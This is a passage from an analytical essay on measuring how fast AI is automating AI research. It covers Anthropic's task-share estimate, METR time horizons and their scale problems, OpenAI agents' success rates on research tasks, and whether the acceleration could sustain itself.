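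Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic have also tried to measure how much of the company's research AI does. They divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision on the tasks it led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that it does not yet have a system that could develop its own successor without people.

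A share is also a poor measure of explosive growth, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent looks small on a graph but cuts the work left to people to a tenth.

### How the measure changes the curve

METR's best-known measure of general AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's January 2026 version, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023, which suggests faster-than-exponential growth.

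However, the steps may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models were passing through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from how METR measures difficulty.

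The measure also has an upper limit. The longest tasks in the January version take a person about 16 hours, and METR warned against using it beyond that. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

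Ord describes a deeper problem that longer tasks cannot fix: a system's horizon would be infinite if it were perfectly reliable on tasks of a certain kind, even if it could not do anything harder. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its 50 per cent horizon is about seven hours. If developers cut the hourly risk to 1 per cent, the horizon would rise to 69 hours, and if they removed the risk entirely, the horizon would be infinite. With the same improvements, its success rate on one-hour tasks would rise only from about 90 to 99 and then to 100 per cent.

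Results on real work are different. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. When tasks got twice as long, the odds of success halved in March but fell by about a third in October. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, the length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, a rate of doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate of doubling every year and a half or so. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from two data points a month to much shorter tasks. But their direction agrees with Naam's finding that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters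 had projected.

Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of that gap comes from how the horizon is defined, because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A 33-fold gap alone would matter little for a forecast, since doublings every four months would close it in 20 months. A slower growth rate would matter far more, but the data from inside the companies cover only months.

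Ord also gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, Naam reports that a gain of about five points on the Epoch index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so a straight line on the index is an exponential on METR's graph.

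*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A higher score is good evidence that one system is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. If Lewis is right, whether AI capability is growing exponentially depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Ord's question about asymptotes depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. One reason to track generation times is that they are measured in ordinary units of time.

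### At the edge of what people know

If AI systems slow down once they have absorbed recorded knowledge, the first signs should appear where they have to add something new. The clearest evidence that they can add something new comes from mathematics. AlphaEvolve's new results are easy to verify, since anyone can multiply out its method for 4×4 matrices, check the answers and count the multiplications. But DeepMind chose problems whose solutions could be scored automatically, as AlphaEvolve requires, so its success with about a fifth of them doesn't show how often it would succeed on open problems in general.

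Models do much worse on tasks for which nobody can write such a score. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

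The limit seems to come from the difficulty of selecting better answers, rather than from a shortage of text. Models have plenty of philosophy to learn from, since people have written about it for more than two thousand years. Training that rewards correct answers has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Ord also thinks performance may plateau in such fields. The manioc cook, who could not taste the remaining cyanide, faced a similar difficulty in selecting better methods.

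AI agents are also uneven at routine research work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent that involved launching them, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's staff already know how to do these tasks, so the figures measure how well agents use existing knowledge and are weak evidence of whether they can extend it.

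No general slowdown is visible so far. METR found that Anthropic faced no significant bottlenecks, but this finding covered only the next 12 months, and METR was not confident in it because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

### Which curves the data rule out

METR's data rule out linear growth in the 80 per cent horizon, which rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026. Equal yearly gains would have brought it to 40 minutes in the first year. The same progress could be a straight line on the Epoch index, so even this result depends on the measure.

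The data so far also don't support a sudden jump. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. By AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps, Anthropic is therefore about one year ahead of the earlier trend, compared with ten years in the example of the score that rises ten points at once. But a copying threshold that agents have yet to cross would not show up in these figures.

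A constant exponential is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's index, since the whole interval from 1.5 to 2.8 lies above 1. The industry as a whole could still be growing at a constant exponential rate, because Naam describes Epoch's scores as rising steadily for years and Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

It is much harder to tell whether the acceleration will sustain itself. With an *r* of 1.2, the pace doubles only after five doublings of efficiency. At Tadepalli's baseline rate of about 2.5-fold a year, that would take about three years, whereas Anthropic's pace doubled in one, so something besides this loop probably contributed. AI was taking over a growing share of research from a low starting point, which can raise the pace quickly but only until there is little left to take over. Computing power was also growing, while the calculation of *r* holds it fixed. With *λ* at 0.7,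 tripling the computing power for AI researchers would double the pace even with no improvement in their efficiency.
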